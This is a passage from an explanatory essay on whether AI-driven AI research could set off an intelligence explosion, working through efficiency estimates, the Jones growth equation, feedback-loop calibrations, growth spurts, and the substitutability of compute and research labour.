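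A better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which researchers worked out in 2022, contributes a factor of 3.7, and all the other improvements together contribute a factor of 2.6. Multiplying these by the Transformer's gain gives a total of about 3,360, or nearly twelve doublings of efficiency. The Transformer accounts for 72% of those doublings, and the Transformer and the rebalancing together for 88%.

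This conflicts with Genewein and colleagues' view that the gains came mostly from many small changes, and it weakens the support their view gives Hanson. The Epoch AI study behind the 22,000 figure had also given the Transformer a smaller role, valuing it at almost two years of algorithmic progress. Much of the disagreement comes from whether one assumes an invention is worth the same at every scale.

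A single invention can look like years of steady discovery if its value grows with scale. The compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year. Suppose researchers stop inventing anything and companies just train larger Transformers each year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that efficiency would still appear to improve by about 63% a year when the models are compared with an LSTM given the same compute. That compounds to more than elevenfold over five years, though there would be no gain compared with an ordinary Transformer.

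The Transformer still brought a sizeable jump. Gundlach and colleagues estimate its advantage at 2017 budgets at about 77 times, although that figure is for a modern version that includes later improvements. This is about four years of progress at once at the earlier study's average rate of 2.83 times a year. It would be a big jump by ECI standards, but less than half of the ten years AI Impacts requires.

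The next such jump could be larger if the idea behind it comes late. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* imagines that nobody discovered the Transformer until 2026. Even a badly built one might then be 100 times as efficient as the LSTM, and a good one 1,000 times. The same piece argues that the field would probably not overlook such a large advantage for long. But researchers usually try ideas on small models first, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that some ideas may look useless, or even harmful, until tested at scale.

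Their exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The largest model they trained had only 29 million adjustable numbers, and the 352 comes from extrapolating far beyond the experiments. Even if the true difference between the two designs' rates of improvement is a quarter smaller or larger than measured, the Transformer and the rebalancing still account for most of the gain. But better settings for the LSTM could narrow its gap with the Transformer, and the study stops in 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models. Forethought thinks the reinforcement learning behind those models probably also works better at larger scale, but finds no conclusive evidence.

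### Smooth on which scale?

Whether progress looks steady also depends on the units. Ord gives the example of chess, where ratings use the Elo scale. The best programs have improved roughly in a straight line on that scale, and people sometimes conclude that chess AI has only made linear progress. But Elo is a logarithm. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Suppose a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 400 points every decade. Leaving draws aside:

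- Its rating advantage goes from 0 to 400 to 800, which is a straight line.
- Its odds of winning go from 1 to 1, to 10 to 1, to 100 to 1, which is exponential growth.
- Its chance of winning goes from 50% to 91% to 99%, which looks like progress running out.

These scales all describe the same games, and nothing in the games makes one scale the correct one. The ECI has the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues equate four and a half points with a doubling of training compute, so a steady gain of 14 points a year is equivalent to multiplying compute by between eight and nine every year. The same progress is linear in ECI points and exponential in equivalent compute.

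Smoothly stretching the scale used to measure AI progress can turn a gentle curve into a straight line, so a claim that progress is gradually accelerating means little unless we know what a point on the scale represents. But such stretching can't remove a sudden jump or a sharp change of slope at a particular date. The trend breaks around 2024 and is straight afterwards, so it is stronger evidence of a real change around that time than of a constant pace since.

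A measure can even go to infinity while nothing dramatic happens. Ord's example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* is the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake. A system that does one-hour tasks and gets 90% of them right makes a mistake about every 10 hours. At 99% it makes one about every 100 hours, and at 99.9% about every 1,000. At 100% the time between mistakes is infinite, although reliability is only a tenth of a percentage point higher than at 99.9%.

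METR's time horizon is somewhat like this, so it could rise sharply as models become reliable at the kinds of task METR uses. METR's tests also can't measure very long horizons. Ord notes that METR does not use the current version of the tests to estimate horizons beyond 16 hours, whereas Todd's rough estimate for Mythos Preview was 40 hours. A model with an infinite time horizon would never fail at tasks of that kind, but it could still be poor at learning from experience or coming up with original ideas.

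## When does the feedback loop accelerate?

Two opposing effects determine whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the numbers of staff and chips stayed fixed. Better AI adds to the research workforce, but each improvement tends to make the next one harder to find.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give a simple example. One AI researcher, running on a fixed set of chips, writes one paper a month. The first two papers contain enough ideas to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. What happens next depends on how many papers each further doubling takes:

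- If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months. Progress slows down, although the workforce keeps doubling.
- If each doubling takes one and a half times as many papers (2, 3, 4.5), the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. Progress speeds up, although ideas are still getting harder to find.

The workforce doubles each time, so the loop breaks even if the number of papers needed also doubles. Diminishing returns stop the loop only if they are steeper than that.

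### The Jones equation

Most recent work on this question starts from a model of research and growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it reads:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce improvements twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they produce them only 1.4 times as fast, because people get in each other's way or make the same discovery twice.

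The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). With a fixed number of researchers, every doubling of efficiency divides that growth rate by 2^β, so if β is 1, the growth rate halves each time.

So a fixed number of people can't sustain steady percentage growth. Jones argued that technology had grown steadily because the number of researchers had been growing too. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from farming to semiconductors fit this pattern, since they need more and more research to maintain the same pace of growth.

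AI changes the picture because labour can now depend on efficiency. Suppose AI does all the research. If a better method halves the compute an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Labour is then compute times efficiency, L = C × A, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With compute fixed, efficiency grows exponentially if the exponent on A is exactly 1. If the exponent is greater than 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising. This happens when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r = λ/β is greater than 1.

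This r measures the returns to research as the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doing as much research again as the field has ever done would double efficiency twice.

Not all papers define r the same way. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, r is the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, rather than the ratio λ/β. Both have a threshold at 1, which makes them easy to confuse, but their values differ elsewhere. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.5.

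Ord also points out that this equation describes a growing number of equally able workers, so "labour explosion" describes the result better than "intelligence explosion". He treats it as roughly a lower bound, because the AI could also spend its time becoming smarter when that was more useful. That is fair, but the equation also favours faster growth by assuming that AI already does everything and that research needs only labour.

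### What each case looks like

If λ = 1 and compute is fixed, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the last, because the work needed grows by a factor of 2^β while the workforce doubles. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes six months.

| β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First four doublings, in months | Efficiency after five years |
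|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | Infinite after about 20 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | About 1,000 times higher |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 6, 12, 24, 48 | 11 times higher |

When β is 0.5, the first two doublings take half of the 20 months, and all the others happen in the second half. The early part would look like brisk but ordinary progress. In reality, some limit would slow progress before the end. When β is 1, progress is very fast but never speeds up. When β is 2, efficiency rises in a straight line. After the five years there are eleven times as many AI researchers as at the start, but together they add no more efficiency each month than the original group did.

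A loop that is slowing down can still be fast for a while. Eth and Davidson work out a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, but efficiency still rises about thirtyfold in just under a year. If r is 3, the next four doublings after that first month take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before full automation by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research behind it has grown. Eth and Davidson collect central estimates for five areas of computing from a 2024 study by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho.

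| Area | Central estimate of r | Main weakness as a guide to AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Measures the compute needed to train a system, not to run it |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Measures how much data a system needs, not how much compute |
| Chess programs | 0.8 | The programs did not use modern neural networks |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 | Usually does not involve machine learning |
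| Boolean satisfiability (checking whether logical conditions can all hold at once) | 3.5 | Usually does not involve machine learning |

Image recognition is the closest of these to current AI, and its 90% range for r, 0.8 to 2.4, spans the threshold. The true uncertainty is wider, because the study measured research effort by counting people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. If the newcomers were less productive than the earlier researchers, effort grew more slowly than the head count, and the estimate of r is too low.

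Eth and Davidson's best guess is that r is about 1 to 4 for AI software, with high uncertainty. They reach this range partly by adjusting upwards, suggesting that improvements made after the main training run might double r and that gains in ability not captured by efficiency figures might double it again. Adjusting upwards is reasonable in both cases, but these adjustments are the least well-supported part of the estimate, and without them the evidence suggests an r much closer to 1.

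A bigger problem is that computing power was growing quickly throughout the period. Some of the discoveries probably came from having more chips for experiments. If so, these figures overstate the researchers' contribution, and r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

The value of r will also change over time, and it must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the best that a given set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to think that limit lies only slightly above the first AI able to replace human researchers. But even if r is above 1 today, it could be below 1 by the time such an AI exists.

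### How strong is the loop now?

Whether the loop accelerates depends on r multiplied by how strongly a gain in efficiency increases research effort. If AI did all the research and labour were the only input that mattered, doubling efficiency would double effort, and this second factor would be 1. It should be lower now, because people still do much of the work.

Cunningham and colleagues split the second factor in two, which leaves three quantities to multiply:

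- the returns to research, r;
- the increase in research effort for each additional ECI point;
- the number of ECI points that a given gain in efficiency brings.

If the product is greater than 1, acceleration is self-sustaining. The estimate of r is 1, which assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. To sustain the loop, those points must roughly double research effort, which takes a gain of about 15% per point. Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, a gain of one point, had made its research 15% more productive.

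The actual gain is estimated at about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about 9% per point compounded over 16 points. Multiplying the three terms gives about 0.56, so the loop would need to be nearly twice as strong to accelerate.

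Each of the three terms is partly a guess. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it describes only people's tasks, which are one part of what research needs. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If every input counts in proportion to its cost, making staff four times as productive multiplies total research effort by only 1.6. That is about 3% per ECI point, far below the threshold.

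The value of r could move the answer in either direction, because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. If algorithms improve 10 times a year and research effort still triples annually, r is about 2.1, the threshold drops to about 7% per point, and the 9% estimate is already above it. If algorithms improve only 1.5 times a year, the threshold is over 40%. Research effort is uncertain too, since the companies don't publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents.

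The third term is the best measured, but it relies on better methods and extra chips being interchangeable. If many methods help only in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, then better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips would add fewer points. Cunningham and colleagues work through an extreme case in which ability stops rising until training compute catches up with the algorithms.

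It is therefore sensible to read the calibration as showing that the feedback loop is not yet accelerating, but this reading is far from a measurement. Even if the product were above 1, acceleration might be limited to narrow kinds of work whose results are easy to check.

The 9% is an average over more than a year, and there is also reason to think the gain per point has been rising. Suppose the first eight points multiplied researchers' productivity by 1.25 and the next eight multiplied it by 3.2. The total would still be a factor of four, but the recent gain would be about 15% per point, close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the returns have probably grown in roughly this way, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

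They also suggest estimating the gain per point without asking engineers, by multiplying the value of one ECI point, measured in extra copies of the AI, by the share of research spending that goes on running AI agents. Estimates from 2023 imply that a point is worth roughly 15% to 30% more copies. For the gain to reach 15% per point, AI agents would have to take up about half of all research spending at the top of that range, and all of it at the bottom.

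This share seems to be growing fast. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. To grow that much, it must have started at 1% or less, so we can't tell from the growth alone whether it is now anywhere near half.

### Money, chips and other companies

The calibration holds the number of chips fixed. In practice, better AI earns more money, which buys chips and data that improve the AI further. Spending the money on training compute produces a better model even without new algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues build on a 2026 paper in which Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek work out when a set of connected loops accelerates. In the version Cunningham and colleagues use, the strengths of the loops add up, so the loops together can accelerate even if the software loop is too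 weak to do so alone.

Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.56 and chips make up two thirds of research costs. The loops that run through chips then have to supply the remaining 0.44 to bring the total to 1. By Cunningham and colleagues' formula, they would supply that much if every gain of 4.5 ECI points raised a company's budget by about 20%.

Nobody has a good estimate of how much revenue a better model causes. Revenue at the leading companies has been growing about threefold a year while ECI scores have risen 14 points a year, or roughly 40% more revenue for every four and a half points. But some of that growth probably came from customers taking up models that already existed, and investors rather than sales fund most of the companies' spending. The evidence for the wider economy is weaker still. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which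 nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

These loops are also slower than the software loop, because it takes time to turn money into data centres and chip factories. A single company can buy more chips without raising their price much, but the whole industry can't until production expands.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that even if the software loop proved too weak, AI could drive acceleration by improving chip design and production. It says acceleration is more likely than not once AI improves both software and chip technology, and very likely eventually if AI also expands chip production. Past returns to hardware research have been high. Eth and Davidson cite an r of about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. They warn that both figures may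 be too high, because some of the improvement came from factories gaining experience and growing larger.

Companies also learn from one another, which can matter as much as their internal progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives much the same threshold as Cunningham and colleagues for a single laboratory, then extends it to several. If two laboratories each have an internal loop with a strength of 0.7, neither would accelerate alone. But if improvements at each one also add 0.4 to the other's loop, through published research, shared tools or staff who change jobs, the combined strength is 1.1 and the pair accelerates. An estimate based on one company's internal loop could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

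### Naam's objection

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much further from the threshold, at five to ten times too weak to sustain itself (*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, 2026). He still expects AI to improve far faster than nearly any other technology, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

A single input can account for most of the gap between "five to ten times" and the "nearly twice" that follows from the 9% estimate. If the engineers' fourfold gain raises total research effort by a factor of only 1.6, because staff are a third of the cost, the strength of the loop falls from 0.56 to about 0.19, and the loop would need to be about five times as strong to accelerate.

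Naam's other arguments are about diminishing returns. According to the economics writer Noah Smith's summary in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), Naam argues that data from OpenAI show AI automating only short pieces of research, that each gain in ability should add less speed than the one before, that faster progress will need exponentially more money and compute, and that there was no sign yet of acceleration. Smith also describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has sped up but that each further unit of it has cost more. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

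The argument about exponential cost depends heavily on the scale used to measure ability. Each ECI point takes the same percentage increase in effective compute, so a graph of ECI against spending would flatten out even if research had not become any harder. Cunningham and colleagues instead use the exponential of the ECI for their algebra, which rises by about 6.5% for each 1% increase in compute. The same test results therefore show steeply diminishing returns on the first scale and steeply increasing returns on the second.

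The whole loop is equally strong on both scales, because stretching the scale makes one of the multiplied terms larger and another smaller by the same factor. So this reply weakens the argument from rising costs but does not change the "five to ten times" estimate.

Ideas are probably getting harder to find, but that doesn't settle whether progress will accelerate. Nearly everyone in this debate already assumes this, with β above zero. If β is 0.5, each doubling takes 1.4 times as much work as the last, and progress still accelerates without limit. Naam needs evidence that research is getting harder faster than AI is adding to the research effort.

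The lack of visible acceleration was never strong evidence that the feedback loop is below the threshold for acceleration, and it has become weaker since September because Claude Fable 5.2 scored about six points above the trend. Burtsev shows that a loop just past the threshold can look like ordinary progress at first, and that a loop below it can produce very fast progress if enough people and chips are added.

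Naam asks whether even fully autonomous AI research would run away, but any measurement made now describes research in which people still do much of the work. As AI takes over more of it, a gain in efficiency should add more to research effort. If AI did all the work and research needed only labour, the outcome would depend on r alone. Cunningham and colleagues assume that r is exactly 1, which is on the boundary, while Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 lies almost entirely above it.

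## Why might self-improvement come in spurts?

AI helps much more with some parts of AI research than with others, though most models of the feedback loop treat research as a single activity that better AI speeds up evenly. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to cause growth spurts, in which AI progress accelerates for a while and then slows because some part of the process has not kept up. Progress may accelerate again once AI can speed up that part too, much as Yudkowsky's stalled AI starts improving again after a breakthrough.

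### A model of a growth spurt

Suppose that making a model takes two processes, and that AI helps to improve only one of them. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, the compute each process uses is one divided by its efficiency, so the total is:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here A is overall algorithmic efficiency, A₁ is the efficiency of the process AI can't improve, and A₂ is the efficiency of the process it can. If A₁ and A₂ both start at 1, each process initially uses one unit of compute.

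| Stage | A₁ | A₂ | Compute used | Overall gain since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 2 | None |
| AI improves the second process tenfold | 1 | 10 | 1.1 | 1.8 times |
| AI improves the second process without limit | 1 | Unlimited | 1 | 2 times |
| AI improves both processes tenfold | 10 | 10 | 0.2 | 10 times |

The gains shrink quickly. Four doublings of A₂ in a row raise overall efficiency by 33%, 20%, 11% and 6%.

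This also weakens the feedback loop, which accelerates only while its strength is above 1. That strength depends partly on how much a gain in A₂ raises overall efficiency, which in turn depends on the second process's share of the compute. Suppose the strength starts at 1.5, when the second process uses half the compute. Once A₂ has doubled, that process uses only a third, and the strength has fallen to 1. Improvements to the second process stop speeding up at that point, and overall progress starts to slow even earlier.

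If AI later learns to improve the first process as well, the resulting spurt can be much larger than the earlier one. A tenfold gain in the second process made the whole 1.8 times as efficient, and a tenfold gain in the first process after that multiplies its efficiency by another 5.5.

A spurt can also end because an algorithm nears its maximum efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a neural network's arithmetic on a chip. If a kernel already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, no AI can more than double its speed. In 2025, Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve made an important kernel for training its Gemini models 23% faster, according to *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026). If that kernel had started at 50%, three such gains would have used up nearly all the room for improvement. Unlike a bottleneck,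 which a better AI can clear, this kind of limit can be raised only by changing the chips or the algorithm.

### Weak links

Computer engineers know the bottleneck problem as Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967 and was originally about programs that run on several processors. Steps that must run one after another limit how much extra processors can help. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to people working with AI, where the novel part of a task is the part that won't speed up.

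If AI can't speed up 10% of the work, the work as a whole can go at most ten times faster. If AI does the other 90% ten times faster than people, the overall speedup is 5.3 times. If AI is 100 times faster, the overall speedup is 9.2 times, and if it is 1,000 times faster, only 9.9 times.

When AI can do half the work, it can at most double the speed. The limit rises to tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%, and it disappears at 100%. This is the main argument for a late and sharp acceleration, but such an acceleration requires AI to master the last few tasks at about the same time.

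Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, build the same idea into a model of the economy. They call it a "weak link" model because the tasks that are essential but hard to improve hold back everything else. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, they point out, yet economic growth has not accelerated. When they apply the model to research, the result depends on how automation proceeds:

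- If machines take over some research tasks and automation then stops, research gets a one-off boost and growth eventually returns to its old rate. This is a growth spurt.
- If machines take over a fixed share of the remaining tasks every year, growth stays faster. A hundred researchers with a hundred tasks can put one person on each, but when only ten tasks remain they can put ten people on each.
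- If machines can do every task, growth can explode, as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly.

In one of their simulations, automation advances for 30 years, pauses for 30 and then resumes, and economic growth rises and falls with it. They chose that timing to roughly resemble American data, so the simulation shows that spurts are possible rather than likely. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that economic growth won't speed up until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

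Amdahl's law is the strictest version of this argument, because it assumes that research needs every kind of work in fixed proportions. Researchers can often make up for a shortage of one kind with more of another, for example by running many quick tests instead of thinking hard about which to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) allows for this in a weak-link model of AI research. Suppose people must still do 10% of the tasks and AI labour is unlimited. If one task can't replace another at all, the speed-up is again limited to ten times. But with the paper's central estimate of how easily tasks can replace one another, its formula gives a limit of about 370 times. That estimate comes from models of the wider economy, so it may not suit AI research.

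In this model, acceleration sustains itself only if the share of work that only people can do shrinks fast enough, and so does the compute that AI needs for the work it can already do. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs spanning the published evidence, and both conditions held in 49% of them. The compute condition alone failed in 37%, the automation condition alone in 7%, and both in 7%. Hard-to-automate tasks are therefore a less likely obstacle than compute. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also conclude that such tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough, but they note that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard.

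The simulations probably understate the risk of a stall. Tadepalli measures a task's difficulty only by how long it takes a person, and assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the remaining work. Automation in the simulations can't stall on a task that is short but difficult, such as deciding whether a surprising result is real. Current AIs are weak at this kind of judgement, so a spurt could plausibly end there.

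### Narrow and broad acceleration

Even if the feedback loop keeps accelerating, it may speed up progress in only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could improve quickly at optimising code and raising benchmark scores while its other abilities lagged, perhaps because those depend on data that better algorithms don't supply.

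Broad progress could slow down even as algorithms improve at a faster rate. Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, but these doublings add 10, 4 and 1.6 points on some scale of broad ability. Broad ability then rises by 0.83 points a month, then 0.67, then 0.53.

Cunningham and colleagues think near-term acceleration is more likely to be narrow, and expect it mainly in work that a computer can check, such as software, games and mathematics. This fits Epoch AI's finding that the measures that have sped up since 2024 lean towards programming and mathematics. Narrow acceleration could still be dangerous. Jones warns that someone could use an AI that was superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

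A narrow acceleration could turn into a spurt if the next big advance required abilities that the AI lacked. It could also become broad, for example if an AI that was only trying to raise a benchmark score discovered how to make models learn from far fewer examples and keep learning while in use, which would help with almost everything.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty compare research to picking apples. People can reach the whole tree, though slowly. An AI agent is like a robot that picks quickly and cheaply but can't reach the high branches. The share of apples still on the tree is:

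λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1−λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

The first term covers the low apples and the second covers the high ones. λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. Suppose half the apples are low, r_H is 0.1 for every $1,000 spent, and r_A is 0.5.

| Amount spent | Share picked by people alone | Share picked by the agent alone |
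|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 18% | 32% |
| $6,600 | 48% | 48% |
| $20,000 | 86% | 50% |

Running the agent for longer soon adds almost nothing. It is therefore best to spend on the agent first and then go back to paying people, who continue at their old rate from a better starting point. Each new generation of AI produces a one-off jump instead of a permanent acceleration. Cunningham and Shetty still expect overall progress to look fairly smooth, because new models come out often, people's discoveries give agents new things to tune, and AI also helps people with their work.

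Imagine AI research as a robot picking apples, where higher apples are harder discoveries and each robot's harvest makes the next robot taller. Progress then depends on how densely apples grow just above the current robot's reach. Suppose 10 extra centimetres of reach bring in enough apples to make the next robot 12 centimetres taller. If this ratio holds, the gains grow from 10 to 12 to 14.4 centimetres, and progress sustains itself. If the apples thin out and each gain is only half the one before, the gains shrink from 10 to 5 to 2.5 centimetres. Growth then stalls unless people pick enough of the higher apples to get the robot past the gap. Progress would therefore come in spurts if the tree had both dense and bare patches.

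Experience up to early 2026 fits the idea that agents mostly find the easy improvements. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. About 20 helped, and together they cut training time by about 11%. Karpathy said that the gains were real but that the work wasn't groundbreaking research. By contrast, a single human invention, a training method called Muon, cut the time in a similar project by 21% and has since spread to much larger models. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that agents could contribute the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work before getting stuck.

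### How far agents get

METR (2026) uses the point where the two lines cross as a measure, called the agent's expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which people and the agent would achieve the same improvement, about $6,600 in the example above. The agent is better value than people only below that amount.

METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contestants and had an AI model assess the work behind each step. METR estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500.

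Six AI models then worked alone, starting from the record set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that held up when METR repeated the tests. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, with a total improvement of about 1.5%, while GPT-5.5 reached $2,300, with an improvement of about 1%. People would have achieved about 4% for $10,000.

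The dollar figures are very uncertain. If people need $10,000 for each 1%, the horizon for Opus 4.8 is $14,400, and if they need $1,000, it is $120. METR thinks it probably underestimated the human cost, which would make the agents look worse than they are. The agents' starting point also included some improvements by AI, so part of the easy work was already done. But the contest's maintainer would have accepted only some of Opus 4.8's changes, worth about 60% of its speed-up, partly because some of the others worked only for the contest's exact target.

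The way returns changed with spending is more informative. For people, the cost of each 1% gain in speed had stayed about the same while the program doubled in speed, whereas the agents gained less and less from each extra dollar. But even when spending was well into the thousands of dollars, each doubling still brought the newer agents a roughly similar gain, so the limit was not a hard one. It also shifted quickly from one model to another, and the tests did not include Claude Fable 5 or any later model.

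### Where a spurt would start, and how to recognise one

The contest suits agents because each training run takes less than two minutes, though they have to repeat runs to rule out chance. METR expects other work to be cheap to check too, including further training after a model's main training run, making a finished model run more efficiently, and getting more out of it with better prompts and supporting software. A new design for the main training run is much harder to judge, because finding out whether it works at full scale may take millions of dollars of compute. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect AI to help more with running models than with designing them.

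Agents have advanced quickly on tasks with a clear score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a benchmark on which agents beat people at two-hour research tasks but did worse at eight-hour ones. In more recent results collected by Cunningham and colleagues, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but still failed most complex debugging problems.

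A spurt of progress on improvements that take little compute to test could miss the most valuable ones. The Transformer, for example, showed most of its value only at large scale. But if the spurt produced models that need less compute to run, the same chips could run more AI researchers, giving AI more chances to solve the harder problems before the spurt ended.

At first, a spurt would look just like the start of a lasting acceleration. The best early way to tell them apart would be to track where resources go. In the two-process example, the process that AI couldn't improve went from using half the compute to using 91%. If a company's spending and staff time become concentrated like this in a few slow parts of its research, the spurt is probably nearly over, but if those parts are speeding up too, the acceleration could last.

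The expenditure horizon offers another sign. If an agent's returns to spending stopped falling faster than people's, its results would never fall behind theirs as spending rose, and it would have no horizon to measure. METR notes that if this happened across all of frontier AI research, that research would count as automated by many definitions. Such a result would be weak evidence in a two-minute contest, but hard to explain as a spurt in the easy work if it occurred in the design of new architectures.

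Outsiders can see little of this now. Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report what share of research contributions comes from AI, how fast algorithmic efficiency is rising, and how much hard-to-automate tasks are slowing progress.

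## Can a shortage of computing power stop the loop?

AI can give a company more researchers much faster than anyone can build chips. Sceptics argue that this mismatch will stop the feedback loop. Researchers can't tell by thinking alone which ideas will improve a model, so they have to run tests, which take compute. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers and no more chips, most of their ideas would have to wait to be tested.

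Cleverer researchers would presumably make better use of the chips. Sceptics reply that a company can optimise its experiments only so far. After that, they argue, progress slows because each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, presents this reply and then argues against the sceptics.

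The Jones equation leaves out this problem when labour is the only input to research. If compute is a second input, the outcome depends on how well extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips.

### Substitutes or complements?

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company trying to keep its costs down will use about σ% more compute per researcher. The standard formula with a constant elasticity, known as CES, is:

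Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here Y is research effort, K is experimental compute, L is labour (human or AI), and α is the weight on compute. Suppose α is 0.5 and K, L and Y all start at 1, and that labour then rises a hundredfold while compute stays fixed. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and research effort becomes (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and research effort becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or just under 2.

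| σ | ρ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Most that any amount of labour can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (good substitutes) | 0.5 | 30 times | No limit |
| 1 | 0 | 10 times | No limit |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6 times | 32 times |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 3.9 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 (strict complements) | – | No change | No change |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for the feedback loop once AI can do all the research labour but the stock of chips is fixed:

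- If σ is above 1, progress accelerates without limit when r is above 1, just as it does when research needs only labour.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research costs has to be above 1.
- If σ is below 1, progress can accelerate without limit only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a fixed team of people could then have set off an explosion without any help from AI.

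Even the middle case makes a big difference. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that compute makes up about two thirds of research spending. That leaves a third for labour, which would raise the threshold for r from 1 to 3. Equivalently, we can keep the threshold at 1 and divide r by three. Eth and Davidson's range for r, which was almost entirely above 1, then becomes about 0.3 to 1.3, which is mostly below it.

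### Four companies and two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over this period, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute and labour are good substitutes, the companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee.

The estimated elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, σ, is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. If the two have equal weights (α = 0.5), a hundredfold rise in labour would multiply research effort by about 35, even with no extra chips.

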